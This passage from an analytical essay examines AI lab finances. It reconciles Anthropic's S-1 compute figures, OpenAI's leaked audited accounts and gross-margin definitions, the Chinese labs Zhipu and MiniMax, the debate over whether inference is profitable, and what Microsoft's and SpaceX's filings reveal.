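The revaluation matters to Anthropic's earlier shareholders, who gave up part of the company that turned out to be worth far more than the loan. But its size depends on what investors will pay for Anthropic, so it doesn't help estimate the cost of a model. The operating loss for the same six months was $693 million. Operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash, compared with using $1.5 billion a year earlier, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) counts the company as profitable on that basis. But cash flow understates costs because it leaves out pay in shares.

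### Compute efficiency

Anthropic's own summary measure is "compute efficiency", which is revenue divided by compute and infrastructure expense. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, gives 2.08 for the second quarter of 2026, based on revenue of $11.6 billion and compute spending of $5.6 billion. The inverse, compute spending per dollar of revenue, fell from $2.51 in the first quarter of 2025 to $0.48 in the second quarter of 2026.

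| Quarter | Compute per dollar of revenue | Compute efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | $2.51 | 0.40 |
| Third quarter of 2025 | $1.48 | 0.68 |
| First quarter of 2026 | $0.72 | 1.40 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $0.48 | 2.08 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $0.58 | 1.72 |

Despite its name, the ratio of compute spending to revenue can't establish that Anthropic's chips were producing tokens more cheaply, though they may have been. Between the first quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, compute spending rose about sixfold and revenue about 31-fold. If serving took 20 cents of each dollar of revenue in both quarters, then serving costs grew from $75 million to $2.3 billion, and the rest of the compute bill, mostly research, grew from about $870 million to $3.2 billion. The ratio would then fall from $2.51 to 48 cents with no change in serving cost relative to revenue,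 because the research is spread over more sales.

The ratio also changes with prices. Higher prices raise it if customers keep buying, and a price cut lowers it even if serving costs haven't changed.

The ratio of compute to revenue also depends on luck and planning, since Anthropic typically contracts for compute 12 to 18 months ahead. Strauss and O'Reilly compare this to an airline that leases aircraft and has to pay for them whether or not it fills the seats. In the second quarter of 2026, revenue rose 144% and compute 64%, so the ratio improved sharply. In the third quarter, revenue rose 47% and compute 77%, so the ratio got worse. Part of that swing must come from how well Anthropic had predicted demand a year earlier.

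### The third quarter

Anthropic, quoted by Rijo, attributes its operating loss mainly to $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments, which cost "significantly more" than comparable compute on multi-year contracts, and to $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' charitable donations.

The donation charge, which has nothing to do with the cost of AI, was $1.96 billion, more than three times the operating loss (东方财富网, *Anthropic第三季度营收170亿美元同比增长1127% 调整后营业利润24.63亿美元*, 2026). Without it, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.39 billion, or 8.2% of revenue, close to the second quarter's 8.4%. The return to an operating loss is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic's models had become uneconomic.

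Compute costs did rise from 48% to 58% of revenue, and the adjusted operating margin fell from 19% to 15%. The short-term contracts accounted for just over half of the quarter's compute bill, and their effect depends on how much extra they cost, which Anthropic describes only as significant.

| If short-term compute cost this much more than long-term | Third-quarter compute bill at long-term prices | Share of revenue |
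|---|---|---|
| 25% | $8.9 billion | 52% |
| 50% | $8.2 billion | 48% |
| 100% | $7.4 billion | 43% |

A premium of about 50% would account for the whole deterioration. In that case, Anthropic used no more compute per dollar of revenue in the third quarter than in the second, but paid more for it. The premium reflects scarcity, like the extra that customers pay when a lab is short of chips, and it should shrink as long-term capacity arrives.

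The Colossus 1 contract with SpaceX may be a large part of the $5.0 billion. According to Rolfes (2026), in *Anthropic*, an analyst's note for the data firm PitchBook, the contract costs $1.25 billion a month from July, after a discounted start, and either side can leave with 90 days' notice. Three months at that rate come to $3.75 billion.

Anthropic's prices also fell. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, quotes the company's estimate that price cuts on new model versions and contractual discounts took about $600 million off revenue between the two quarters. With that money added back, compute would have been 56% of revenue instead of 58%, so lower prices explain about two of the ten points. (This ignores any extra usage that the lower prices brought in.)

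### What the compute line covers

The compute line can be used as a limit on serving cost only if it includes serving. The 2025 figures strongly suggest that it covers both serving and training. 凤凰网's *Anthropic三季度营收168亿美元，撑得起2万亿美元IPO吗？* (2026) puts compute and infrastructure at $7.3 billion that year and describes it as the compute needed to train and run the models.

Figures leaked before the filing also suggest that the $7.3 billion covers both training and inference. Epoch AI, working from reports in The Information, had estimated that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025. The total of $6.8 billion is within 7% of the filing's figure. If the $7.3 billion covered only inference, Anthropic would have spent $1.59 on inference for each dollar of revenue, which is inconsistent with the 40% gross margin that The Information reported. If it covered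 only training, it would be almost 80% higher than Epoch AI's training estimate.

The 2025 accounts probably don't include another large compute expense outside the compute line. Revenue of $4.6 billion and an operating loss of $8.06 billion imply operating costs of about $12.7 billion, of which $5.4 billion was not in that line. If $4.1 billion of that had been for training, Anthropic would have had only $1.3 billion to pay its staff, market its products and cover the cloud marketplaces' share of sales. That seems far too little, because its employees' pay in shares alone was probably substantial.

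### A limit on serving cost

Counting all compute spending as the cost of serving customers, as if Anthropic had done no training, leaves 52% of revenue in the second quarter and 42% in the third. Some of the compute certainly went on training, so the true cost of serving was lower and the share left over was higher.

Anthropic's average markup over serving compute was at least 108% in the second quarter and at least 72% in the third. The compute cost used to calculate these limits includes compute for free users and for subscribers who use far more than they pay for. It also includes rent on idle chips, because Anthropic has mostly bought cloud services and recorded the expense as the capacity became available.

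So on average Anthropic sold tokens for at least the cost of the compute used to produce them. It may still have lost money on its heaviest subscribers, but revenue from other customers more than covered any such losses.

The limit also shows that serving has become cheaper relative to revenue. By Epoch AI's figures, inference took 60 cents of each dollar of revenue in 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, all of Anthropic's compute took 48 cents, so inference can't have taken more than that. In the third quarter, total compute was still slightly under 60 cents. The comparison with 2025 assumes, as Epoch AI does, that the 40% gross margin for that year reflected only compute. If it also reflected customer support or payments to cloud companies, inference compute took less than 60 cents in 2025 and may not have fallen as much.

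Marketplace fees are the biggest known cost that the limit omits. Strauss and O'Reilly report that more than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic reports these sales gross, so it must record the marketplaces' share as a cost, presumably outside the compute line. Anthropic doesn't disclose what it pays, but if we assume that 40% of revenue came this way and the cloud companies kept a fifth of it, they would receive 8 cents of each dollar of reported revenue. The share left after compute and marketplace fees would then be at least 44% in the second quarter and 34% in the third. On net revenue, the second quarter's compute efficiency would be 1.91 instead of 2.08.

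The costs of customer support and of the engineers who keep the service running also fall outside the compute line. They are probably small next to $5.6 billion of compute, but including them would lower the gross margin, while excluding the training in the compute line would raise it. The share of revenue left after compute is therefore not a gross margin.

The ratio will also become harder to compare between periods. Anthropic spent only $482 million on capital equipment in the first half of 2026, so assumptions about how long chips last had little effect on its expenses. It is starting to lease equipment directly, and accountants spread those costs over time, so its reported compute expense will depend more on such assumptions.

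How far the true serving cost lies below the limit depends on how Anthropic divided its compute between serving and training.

| Share of compute spent on serving | Serving compute per dollar of revenue, Q2 | Same, Q3 | Revenue as a multiple of serving compute, Q2 | Same, Q3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (the limit) | $0.48 | $0.58 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 60% | $0.29 | $0.35 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| 40% | $0.19 | $0.23 | 5.2 | 4.3 |
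| 20% | $0.10 | $0.12 | 10.4 | 8.6 |

Epoch AI estimates that serving took about 40% of compute spending in 2025. If that share still held in the second quarter of 2026, serving compute would have fallen from 60 cents per dollar of revenue to 19 cents in a few months. Such a fast fall seems less likely than a higher share for serving, because revenue has grown so much faster than compute.

The table also allows a loose test of the earlier claims about API prices. If Anthropic's average revenue were ten times what it spent on serving compute, serving would have used only about a fifth of its compute. If the ratio were four, serving would have used about half. But Alderson's ratio of ten and SemiAnalysis's ratio of four are for API prices, and heavy subscribers pay much less per token than API customers. Anthropic's average ratio could therefore be well under ten even if its API ratio were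 ten.

Growth between quarters can give a tighter limit on serving costs, but only if training compute didn't fall and the serving cost per dollar of revenue stayed the same. From the first quarter to the second, Anthropic's revenue rose by $6.8 billion and its compute costs by $2.2 billion, so under those assumptions serving cost at most 32 cents per dollar of revenue. Training compute may have fallen, though, because a lab with fixed capacity and a sudden rush of customers is quite likely to move chips from research to serving. Serving costs would then have risen by more than total compute costs. The same calculation for the next quarter gives 80 cents, which is higher than the simple limit and so doesn't tighten it.

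### What the accounts leave out

The limit is a fraction of revenue, so converting it to a cost per token requires the number of tokens. Strauss and O'Reilly point out that Anthropic doesn't report how many tokens its models processed for customers, nor its revenue or cost per token. If it had sold 2,000 trillion tokens in the third quarter, its average revenue would have been $8.48 per million tokens and its serving compute would have cost at most $4.93 per million. At 10,000 trillion tokens, those figures would have been $1.70 and $0.99. The accounts are consistent with either case, so nobody can use them to check the hardware-based estimates of dollars per million tokens.

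Strauss and O'Reilly also note that Anthropic doesn't disclose how much of its contracted capacity has been delivered or is in use. Serving another million tokens costs far less when chips are idle than when they are fully used, but the compute bill could be the same in either case.

The compute line also combines serving with training, so a reader can't tell how much Anthropic spent on developing its models. Even if Anthropic reported the two separately, a reader would still have to divide the research spending among models.

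### Scoring the earlier estimates

Readers can check outsiders' earlier estimates against the filing, as long as they compare each estimate with a figure for the same measure of profit or cost.

Rolfes's PitchBook note of 9 June put Anthropic's gross margin at about 29% in the first quarter and 44% in the second. These figures are the shares of revenue left after compute costs, which were 71 cents per dollar of revenue in the first quarter and a projected 56 cents in the second. The actual shares left were 28% and 52%, so the first-quarter figure was nearly exact and the second-quarter figure was eight points too low. But neither was a gross margin in the usual sense, because the compute costs included training and the calculation ignored marketplace fees. For that reason, the filing can't confirm or refute a 44% gross margin, and the note's comparisons with other companies' gross margins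 are unreliable.

The note's warning about timing has held up better. Rolfes wrote that the third quarter would be the real test, because the discount on Colossus would have ended, and that a reversal would suggest the second quarter's gains came partly from timing. Compute did rise again, to 58 cents per dollar, but it stayed well below the first quarter's 72 cents, so some of the gains since the winter lasted.

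Projections of the second-quarter profit were too low. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, which tried to reconstruct the accounts before their release, repeated reports that Anthropic projected revenue of $10.9 billion and an operating profit of $559 million. Revenue was 6% higher. According to Rolfes, the projected profit included training costs but excluded share pay, so it should be compared with the adjusted result of $2.24 billion, which was four times as large. Operating profit after deducting share pay was $974 million, also well above the projection. Rolfes had thought that share pay of $0.5 billion to $1.5 billion might push this figure below zero. The items that Anthropic left out of its adjusted result came to $1.26 billion, within that range, but the underlying profit was much larger than expected.

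*Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B*, written for SemiAnalysis by Brookhart, Huang and Patel (2026), forecast in July that third-quarter profit would exceed $1 billion. Whether the forecast was right depends on the measure of profit, which the headline doesn't specify. It was right about the adjusted result, a profit of $2.46 billion, but wrong about the operating result, a loss of $567 million. It was also right about operating profit before the donation charge, a charge that an analyst counting chips and customers could hardly have predicted. On net profit it was wrong by more than $24 billion.

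| Source of the estimate | What it measured | Estimate | Filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2025 compute, training plus inference | $6.8 billion | $7.3 billion |
| Epoch AI | 2025 total expenses | $9.7 billion | About $12.7 billion |
| Rolfes | Q1 2026 compute per dollar of revenue | $0.71 | $0.72 |
| Rolfes | Q2 2026 compute per dollar of revenue | $0.56 | $0.48 |
| Augment | Q2 2026 operating profit, apparently before share pay | $0.56 billion | $2.24 billion |
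| Brookhart and colleagues | Q3 2026 profit, measure unspecified | Over $1 billion | $2.46 billion adjusted, −$0.57 billion operating |

Epoch AI's estimates of 2025 show a similar pattern. Its compute total was close, but its estimate of total expenses was about $3 billion too low. It had calculated expenses by adding an "optimistic" projected loss of $5.2 billion to revenue. That loss was EBITDA, which excludes depreciation and amortisation, and which companies often adjust to exclude share pay too.

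Anthropic's preview of its third-quarter results also differed from its accounts. At an investor day on 14 October, it gave revenue of $16.8 billion, $1.70 of revenue for each dollar of compute, and an adjusted operating margin of 11%. Less than three weeks later, the accounts put revenue at $16.96 billion, the ratio at 1.72 and the adjusted margin at 15%. Both sets of figures imply a compute bill of about $9.9 billion, so the gap of roughly $600 million in adjusted profit must come mostly from other costs, or from a change in which costs Anthropic excluded.

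## OpenAI, the Chinese labs and the dispute over margins

OpenAI has not published anything like Anthropic's registration statement. It filed for a listing confidentially on 8 June 2026, according to *OpenAI*, a profile by the investor research site Sacra. A confidential filing lets the regulator review the documents before the public sees them. In September Sam Altman ruled out a listing in 2026, citing AI safety. By November the company had postponed the listing until 2027 and was raising private money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Until OpenAI lists, outsiders have to work from leaks and figures it gives investors.

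### The audited accounts for 2024 and 2025

The most detailed leak is of OpenAI's audited accounts. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026), published in a newsletter critical of the AI industry, gives the main line items, which the Financial Times independently verified.

| $ billion | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.70 | 13.07 |
| Cost of revenue | 2.65 | 7.50 |
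| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 |
| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 |
| General and administrative | 0.91 | 1.57 |
| Operating loss | 8.78 | 20.92 |
| Gross margin (calculated) | 28% | 43% |

Headlines mostly gave OpenAI's 2025 loss as $38.5 billion. Like Anthropic's $80.7 billion, that figure is much larger than the operating loss because it includes a loss from revaluing investors' rights. OpenAI became a for-profit company that year and recorded a $41.55 billion revaluation loss, which brought its net loss to $60.35 billion. It then assigned $21.8 billion of the net loss to other owners of parts of the group, leaving the headline figure. Zitron could not explain this last step.

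Cape Fear Advisors' *OpenAI, adding it up* points out that about 9% of the revenue came from two OpenAI investors, with $867 million from SoftBank and $303 million from Microsoft. Without that money, and with the same costs, the gross margin would have been 37%. Both companies may have been ordinary customers paying ordinary prices, so the 37% figure is a reason to treat the reported margin with caution rather than a corrected margin.

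### Two gross margins for the same year

The audited figures give a gross margin of 42.6% for 2025, but most reports give 33%. The Decoder calls the 33% an "adjusted" gross margin, down from 40% in 2024 and below a 46% target. Muppidi covered the shortfall for The Information in *Why OpenAI, Anthropic Missed Their Own Gross Margin Forecasts*. The audited margin rose by 14 points between 2024 and 2025, while the adjusted one fell by seven.

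A 33% margin on $13.07 billion of revenue implies costs of about $8.8 billion, $1.3 billion more than the audited cost of revenue. Sacra estimates that OpenAI spent $8.4 billion on inference in 2025, which would account for nearly all of the $8.8 billion. So the adjusted margin probably includes the cost of all inference, including inference for free users.

That $8.4 billion is larger than the whole audited cost of revenue. If both figures are right, OpenAI must have recorded at least $0.9 billion of inference elsewhere in its accounts.

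The true amount is probably much larger, because OpenAI's cost of revenue seems to include the share of sales it pays Microsoft under their partnership, as well as the cost of serving. *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference*, an earlier article in the newsletter Where's Your Ed At, reported that this payment was $109.5 million for the second quarter of 2024. It inferred revenue of at least $547.5 million, which assumes a 20% share. For 2025, 20% of OpenAI's revenue would be $2.6 billion.

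The audited accounts show roughly where that money went. OpenAI paid Microsoft $10.59 billion for research and development, $6.05 billion in cost of revenue, $0.53 billion in sales and marketing, and $0.04 billion in administration. The last two amounts are too small to include the $2.6 billion, and a share of sales would not belong in research and development. Unless OpenAI subtracted the payment from revenue, it almost certainly recorded it in cost of revenue.

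That leaves about $4.9 billion for serving, customer support and similar costs, so about $3.5 billion of the $8.4 billion inference cost would be on another line of the accounts. This is 42% of the inference cost, within the 40% to 50% that Sevilla and colleagues estimated for free users. OpenAI's auditors seem to have accepted a cost of revenue that includes Microsoft's share and the cost of serving paying customers, but not the cost of serving free users.

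On that reading, the same business has at least four margins.

| What is deducted from 2025 revenue | Cost ($bn) | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of revenue without Microsoft's share | 4.9 | 63% |
| Cost of revenue as audited | 7.5 | 43% |
| All inference, without Microsoft's share | 8.4 | 36% |
| All inference and Microsoft's share | 11.0 | 16% |

Moving free users' $3.5 billion into cost of revenue lowers the margin from 43% to 16%.

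The first row has some outside support. OpenAI tracks an internal "compute margin", which Fortune (2025) describes as the share of revenue left after the cost of running models for paying users. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI ‘Compute Margin’ Doubles Over Nearly Two Years*, this margin rose from 52% at the end of 2024 to 70% in October 2025. A 63% average for 2025 falls between those two figures.

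The payments to Microsoft are harder to reconcile with this explanation. If free users' compute is in sales and marketing, at most $0.53 billion of it can have come from Microsoft, and other cloud companies must have supplied the remaining $3 billion or so. That is possible but seems high, since Microsoft supplied most of what OpenAI booked as cost of revenue. Some of the free users' compute may be booked as research instead. Under a comment by simonw on Hacker News, someone who runs an inference company wrote that firms usually book free usage as sales and marketing. Another commenter replied that a company could book part of it as research if free users' data was useful there.

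The reconstruction also fails for 2024. A 40% adjusted margin on that year's revenue of $3.7 billion implies costs of $2.2 billion, and the audited cost of revenue, excluding a 20% revenue share for Microsoft, is $1.9 billion. That would leave $0.3 billion for free users, less than a tenth of the 2025 figure, and ChatGPT's free use can't have grown that much in a year. The definition of one of the two measures probably changed. If so, part of the apparent fall in margin from 40% to 33% comes from that change.

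Sacra reports that a deal completed in May 2026 capped OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft at $38 billion in total through 2030. If OpenAI pays 20% until it reaches the cap, the payments will stop after $190 billion of revenue, and its gross margin will then rise by 20 percentage points even if the cost of a token doesn't change.

### Sales through partners

The same problem affects revenue. In September 2026 several outlets reported that OpenAI had annualised revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) of $70 billion, but the figure under OpenAI's own accounting was $50 billion. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, traced the gap to sales through cloud partners. Anthropic reports these sales gross, whereas OpenAI reports some of them net. OpenAI had calculated the $70 billion figure because investors wanted a number comparable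 with Anthropic's.

Suppose OpenAI's third-quarter revenue of $10 billion became $14 billion under Anthropic's method, the same ratio as 50 to 70. Its adjusted operating loss would still be $10.9 billion, but that would be 78% of revenue instead of 109%.

The gross margin could move either way. If it is 40% on the $10 billion, OpenAI's cost of revenue is $6 billion. If OpenAI instead recorded $14 billion of revenue, the partners' $4 billion would become an expense. Counting that as a cost of revenue would lower the gross margin to 29%, while counting it as a selling expense would raise it to 57%. Comparing two labs' gross margins therefore requires checking how each records partner sales and which expense line includes the partners' cut.

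### The first three quarters of 2026

OpenAI's 2026 figures are unaudited and come from documents it showed investors. Some give an operating loss that includes share-based pay, and others an adjusted loss that excludes it. The table makes them comparable. Its first-half figures come from The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter*, the first quarter's adjusted margin from The Decoder's *OpenAI burned through $1.22 per dollar earned*, and the third-quarter figures from Dina (2026), *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. The table assumes that share-based pay is the only difference between the two losses. Subtracting the adjusted loss from the full loss then gives the second quarter's share-based pay, and adding share-based pay to the adjusted loss gives the third quarter's full loss.

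| 2026, $ billion | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 5.7 | 6.7 | 10.0 |
| Adjusted operating loss | 7.0 | 10.1 | 10.9 |
| Share-based pay | 2.3 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Operating loss | 9.3 | 12.3 | 13.5 |
| Adjusted loss per dollar of revenue | $1.22 | $1.50 | $1.09 |

金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) reports third-quarter share-based pay of $2.6 billion. The loss per dollar of revenue fell sharply in that quarter, but costs other than share-based pay rose by $4.1 billion, more than the $3.3 billion increase in revenue. Since OpenAI had cut prices aggressively and was paying for research, the totals don't show whether serving its models became more or less profitable.

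OpenAI's gross margin was 39% in the first quarter of 2026, up from 33%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1*. This is the only gross margin available for 2026. OpenAI expects 52% to 67% in future years. Its margin previously fell short of expectations partly because demand in 2025 exceeded its forecasts and it had to buy more expensive capacity at short notice, as Anthropic did a year later.

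OpenAI also used less cash than its losses suggest. The Next Web's *OpenAI burned $3.7bn in the first quarter, The Information reports* puts its cash burn at $3.7 billion, compared with an operating loss of $9.3 billion. Share-based pay explains $2.3 billion of the difference. Some of the rest may be bills that OpenAI had recorded but not yet paid, since it already owed Microsoft $3.6 billion at the end of 2025.

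### Zhipu and MiniMax

Two Chinese labs, Zhipu and MiniMax, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. They are far smaller than OpenAI, but their prospectuses split gross margin by type of business, which OpenAI's leaked figures do not.

| | Period | Revenue | Gross margin | Research spending as a multiple of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2025 | $13.07 billion | 43% | 1.5 |
| Zhipu | First half of 2025 | 191 million yuan | 50% | 8.4 |
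| MiniMax | First nine months of 2025 | $53 million | 23% | 3.4 |

Zhipu appears to have the best gross margin of the three. But about 85% of its revenue came from installing models for individual customers, mostly businesses and public bodies, at a margin of 59%. That work is closer to selling software than selling tokens. Zhipu's cloud business, where customers pay to call its models, had a slightly negative margin, down from 76% in 2022, before Chinese labs began cutting prices to win customers.

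MiniMax had the opposite pattern. Its consumer apps brought in 71% of revenue but barely covered their direct costs, with a margin of about 5%. Its platform for developers and businesses had a margin of 69%, about the same as OpenAI's paid products. Together they gave MiniMax an overall margin of 23%.

In roughly the same months, one Chinese lab sold API access at cost while another kept more than two thirds of what its API customers paid. Both had similar chips to choose from, and differences in price, product and customers seem more likely to explain the gap than differences in engineering.

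Both labs spend far more on developing models than on serving them. In the first half of 2025, Zhipu spent about 1.1 billion yuan on compute for research, which was roughly 70% of its research spending and nearly six times its revenue.

Accounting rules could in principle change that picture. International standards, which Hong Kong's follow closely, require a company to treat development spending as an asset once it can show that the product is feasible and likely to earn money, and then to amortise it over several years. American rules make companies expense most research and development at once. The research figures in the table are expenses charged against that period's income, so they are reasonably comparable with OpenAI's. If a Chinese lab began to treat a large share of its training spending as an asset, its reported losses would shrink and the figures would no longer be comparable.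 Both labs also recorded large paper losses on investors' preferred shares, much like those on Anthropic's convertible notes.

### Whether inference pays

People who look at these accounts disagree about what causes the losses. Zitron has argued that OpenAI loses money on inference itself, citing quarterly figures for its spending on Microsoft's cloud. OpenAI spent $748 million on inference in the second quarter of 2024 against implied revenue of $548 million, and $1,005 million in the third quarter against $696 million. The Decoder quotes the conclusion that inference spending "appears to scale linearly above revenue". On this view, growth can't end the losses, because each extra dollar of sales brings more than a dollar of extra inference spending. The cost of serving free users, who receive many of the tokens, also counts on this view, since OpenAI has to serve them to have a business.

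The other side holds that paying customers more than cover the cost of serving them, and that labs lose money because they spend so much on future models. Sevilla and colleagues estimated that OpenAI took in about $6 billion while GPT-5 was its main model and spent $4 billion on inference. By that estimate, a third of revenue was left even after counting free users' compute as a cost. This is close to the 33% adjusted margin for 2025, but they worked partly from the same press reports, so the agreement is weak confirmation.

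The quarterly figures are weaker evidence than they look, because the implied revenue was too low. Press reports at the time put OpenAI's revenue at about $283 million a month in June 2024 and $300 million in August, which fits the audited $3.7 billion for the year much better. Using the reported revenue, inference cost about 88% of revenue in the second quarter and 112% in the third. Inference costs about equal to revenue are still a serious problem, but a smaller one than costs 40% above revenue. Some of the inference may also have been for research, since labs constantly run models to test them and to generate training data.

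The audited 2025 accounts count more heavily against the claim. After subtracting all $8.4 billion of inference costs and a full 20% revenue share for Microsoft, $2.1 billion of the year's revenue remains. OpenAI also kept 48 cents of each extra dollar of revenue between 2024 and 2025, as revenue rose by $9.4 billion and cost of revenue by $4.9 billion. The adjusted margins imply 30 cents. If inference costs had risen by more dollars than revenue, OpenAI would have kept none of the increase. They did rise faster in percentage terms, quadrupling while revenue grew about 3.5-fold.

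The accounts don't completely rule out a loss on inference. Cost of revenue might omit more than the cost of serving free users. If $2.1 billion of the $10.59 billion that OpenAI paid Microsoft for research was actually for serving customers, the remaining margin would disappear. Anthropic's registration statement does rule out such a loss for Anthropic, because the company's entire compute bill was smaller than its revenue in the second and third quarters of 2026. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft alone were $17.2 billion in 2025, well above its revenue.

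It is also unclear whether Microsoft charges OpenAI the market price. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue goes to Microsoft, a large shareholder. Suppose the $3.4 billion of that spending that isn't revenue share bought compute at 30% below the market rate. The same compute would cost $4.9 billion at market rates, and OpenAI's gross margin would be 31% instead of 43%.

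The second view is also incomplete. Research and development spending equalled 92% of OpenAI's 2025 operating loss, which supports the claim that development causes most of the loss. But OpenAI would have lost $1.7 billion even without that spending, because its $5.6 billion gross profit didn't cover the $7.3 billion it spent on selling and administration. The equivalent loss in 2024 was smaller, at $1.0 billion, but it was 26% of revenue, compared with 13% in 2025.

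Whether OpenAI would have made money without research again depends on how free users are treated. If their $3.5 billion of compute is counted in sales and marketing, OpenAI would have made a profit of about $1.8 billion in 2025 without research or free users. But it would also have stopped finding new subscribers and lost a growing advertising business, which Sacra estimates at $1 billion of annualised revenue by August 2026.

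Much of the dispute is therefore over which costs a lab could avoid. OpenAI's paying customers very probably cover the cost of serving them, and all inference probably took about 64% of revenue in 2025, or 84% including Microsoft's share of revenue. Zitron is right that a business with only paying customers, and the 63% margin on them, couldn't exist on its own, because paying customers start out as free ones. A lab that stopped developing new models would also probably soon lose its serving margin, since customers on OpenRouter had moved on from every one of the ten most popular models within a year.

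### Why engineering estimates give higher margins

Margins estimated from hardware and API prices are usually higher than those in company accounts. SemiAnalysis's assumption that API prices are four times serving cost implies a margin of 75%, and Alderson's ratio of ten implies 90%. No lab's accounts show an overall gross margin near either figure.

Both kinds of figure can be right because they compare different costs with different revenues. An engineering estimate compares the list price of a token with the cost of producing it on a busy chip. An accountant takes what customers actually paid and subtracts everything the company spent to serve them, including the cost of tokens that brought in no money.

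The table shows the steps from one figure to the other for a hypothetical lab. Its average list price is $10 per million tokens, and producing a million tokens on a fully used chip costs $2. The average customer pays 30% less than list price because of subscriptions, batch rates and negotiated contracts. The lab's chips are idle 30% of the time, free users account for 40% of the compute used to serve people, and cloud partners keep a fifth of the price on 40% of sales.

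| Step | Revenue per million paid tokens | Cost per million paid tokens | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| List price and a fully used chip | $10.00 | $2.00 | 80% |
| After discounts | $7.00 | $2.00 | 71% |
| After idle chips | $7.00 | $2.86 | 59% |
| After free users | $7.00 | $4.76 | 32% |
| After partners' fees | $7.00 | $5.32 | 24% |

The engineers' $2 was correct throughout. Discounts cut the revenue from each token, and idle chips spread the rent over fewer tokens.

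Free use lowers the gross margin most, because the lab serves five tokens for every three it sells. Idle time makes this effect larger by raising the cost of each free token. If the lab booked free use as marketing, its reported gross margin would be 51% instead of 24%. DeepSeek's 84.5% theoretical margin for one day left out discounts, free use and the chips it moved to research at night.

The same steps in reverse give a rough check on the engineering ratios. OpenAI's 70% compute margin means that paying users brought in 3.3 times the cost of running models for them. If OpenAI's API prices were four times serving cost, its paying users would be paying about 17% less than list price on average. If they were ten times serving cost, the average discount would be 67%. A large discount is plausible for heavy subscribers, some of whom get usage worth many times their fee, but much less plausible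 for companies that pay by the token. An average of 67% would require subscribers to account for most of OpenAI's usage, and OpenAI doesn't publish how its tokens divide between the two groups.

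## What suppliers' and investors' filings reveal

OpenAI doesn't publish accounts, but many of the companies it deals with do. Suppliers record a lab's spending as revenue, and large shareholders record part of its losses as their own, so their filings sometimes contain figures that the lab has kept private.

### OpenAI's loss in Microsoft's accounts

A company that owns enough of another to influence but not control it normally uses the equity method, adding its share of the other company's profit to its own each quarter or subtracting its share of the loss. Microsoft accounted for its OpenAI stake this way. Microsoft (2025) reported net income of $27.7 billion for the quarter ended 30 September 2025, or $30.8 billion without OpenAI. The Deep Dive's *Microsoft Filing Implies $11.5B Loss For OpenAI* divided the $3.1 billion difference by Microsoft's 27% stake and estimated that OpenAI lost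 about $11.5 billion that quarter.

Both numbers in that division are wrong, but the errors nearly cancel. The $3.1 billion is Microsoft's share of the loss after tax. Before tax, the share was $4.1 billion, according to Calcbench's *Microsoft and Its OpenAI Losses* (2025). The 27% stake dates from OpenAI's reorganisation in late October, after the quarter had ended. Microsoft held 32.5% during the quarter, and a Bernstein analyst used that stake to estimate OpenAI's loss at about $12 billion, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Lost $12 Billion in the Previous Quarter*.

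| OpenAI's implied loss, $ billion | 27% stake | 32.5% stake |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's share after tax, $3.1 billion | 11.5 | 9.5 |
| Microsoft's share before tax, $4.1 billion | 15.2 | 12.6 |

The best estimate of OpenAI's loss for the quarter is therefore $12.6 billion, but it is a poor guide to what OpenAI spent on AI. OpenAI's audited operating loss for 2025 was $20.9 billion, an average of $5.2 billion a quarter. Most of the difference probably came from the revaluation of investors' rights, which added $41.55 billion to OpenAI's net loss that year. The method seems to have worked better a year earlier, when Microsoft's share of the loss was $688 million. If Microsoft's stake was also 32.5% then, OpenAI lost about $2.1 billion that quarter, close to its average quarterly operating loss of $2.2 billion in 2024.

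The equity method can also stop showing a company's losses, because an investor normally stops recording its share of them once that share has used up the money it has invested and promised. Microsoft had promised OpenAI $13 billion and paid $11.6 billion of it, according to a filing quoted in Windows Central's *Microsoft obscures OpenAI's $11.5 billion loss last quarter*. Three quarters with a $4.1 billion share of OpenAI's losses would bring Microsoft close to that limit. Once it reached the limit, OpenAI's losses could grow without affecting Microsoft's results.

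### What Anthropic pays SpaceX

A supplier's filing can give an actual price. SpaceX, which develops the Grok models as well as rockets, disclosed in its May 2026 filing to sell shares that Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for Colossus through May 2029 (Willison, 2026). Either side could end the agreements on 90 days' notice.

The June version of the prospectus described the capacity as about 325,000 Nvidia chips, according to Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*. With about 730 hours in a month, the rent is

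$1.25 billion ÷ (325,000 × 730) = $5.27 per chip-hour

This price is more than twice the top of Lee's range for long-term rents on the H100. Some of the chips are newer and faster, so they should cost more. The short notice period probably also raised the price. Elon Musk wrote that SpaceX had asked for the short term. The company told the regulator that it could easily find other customers because frontier compute was scarce.

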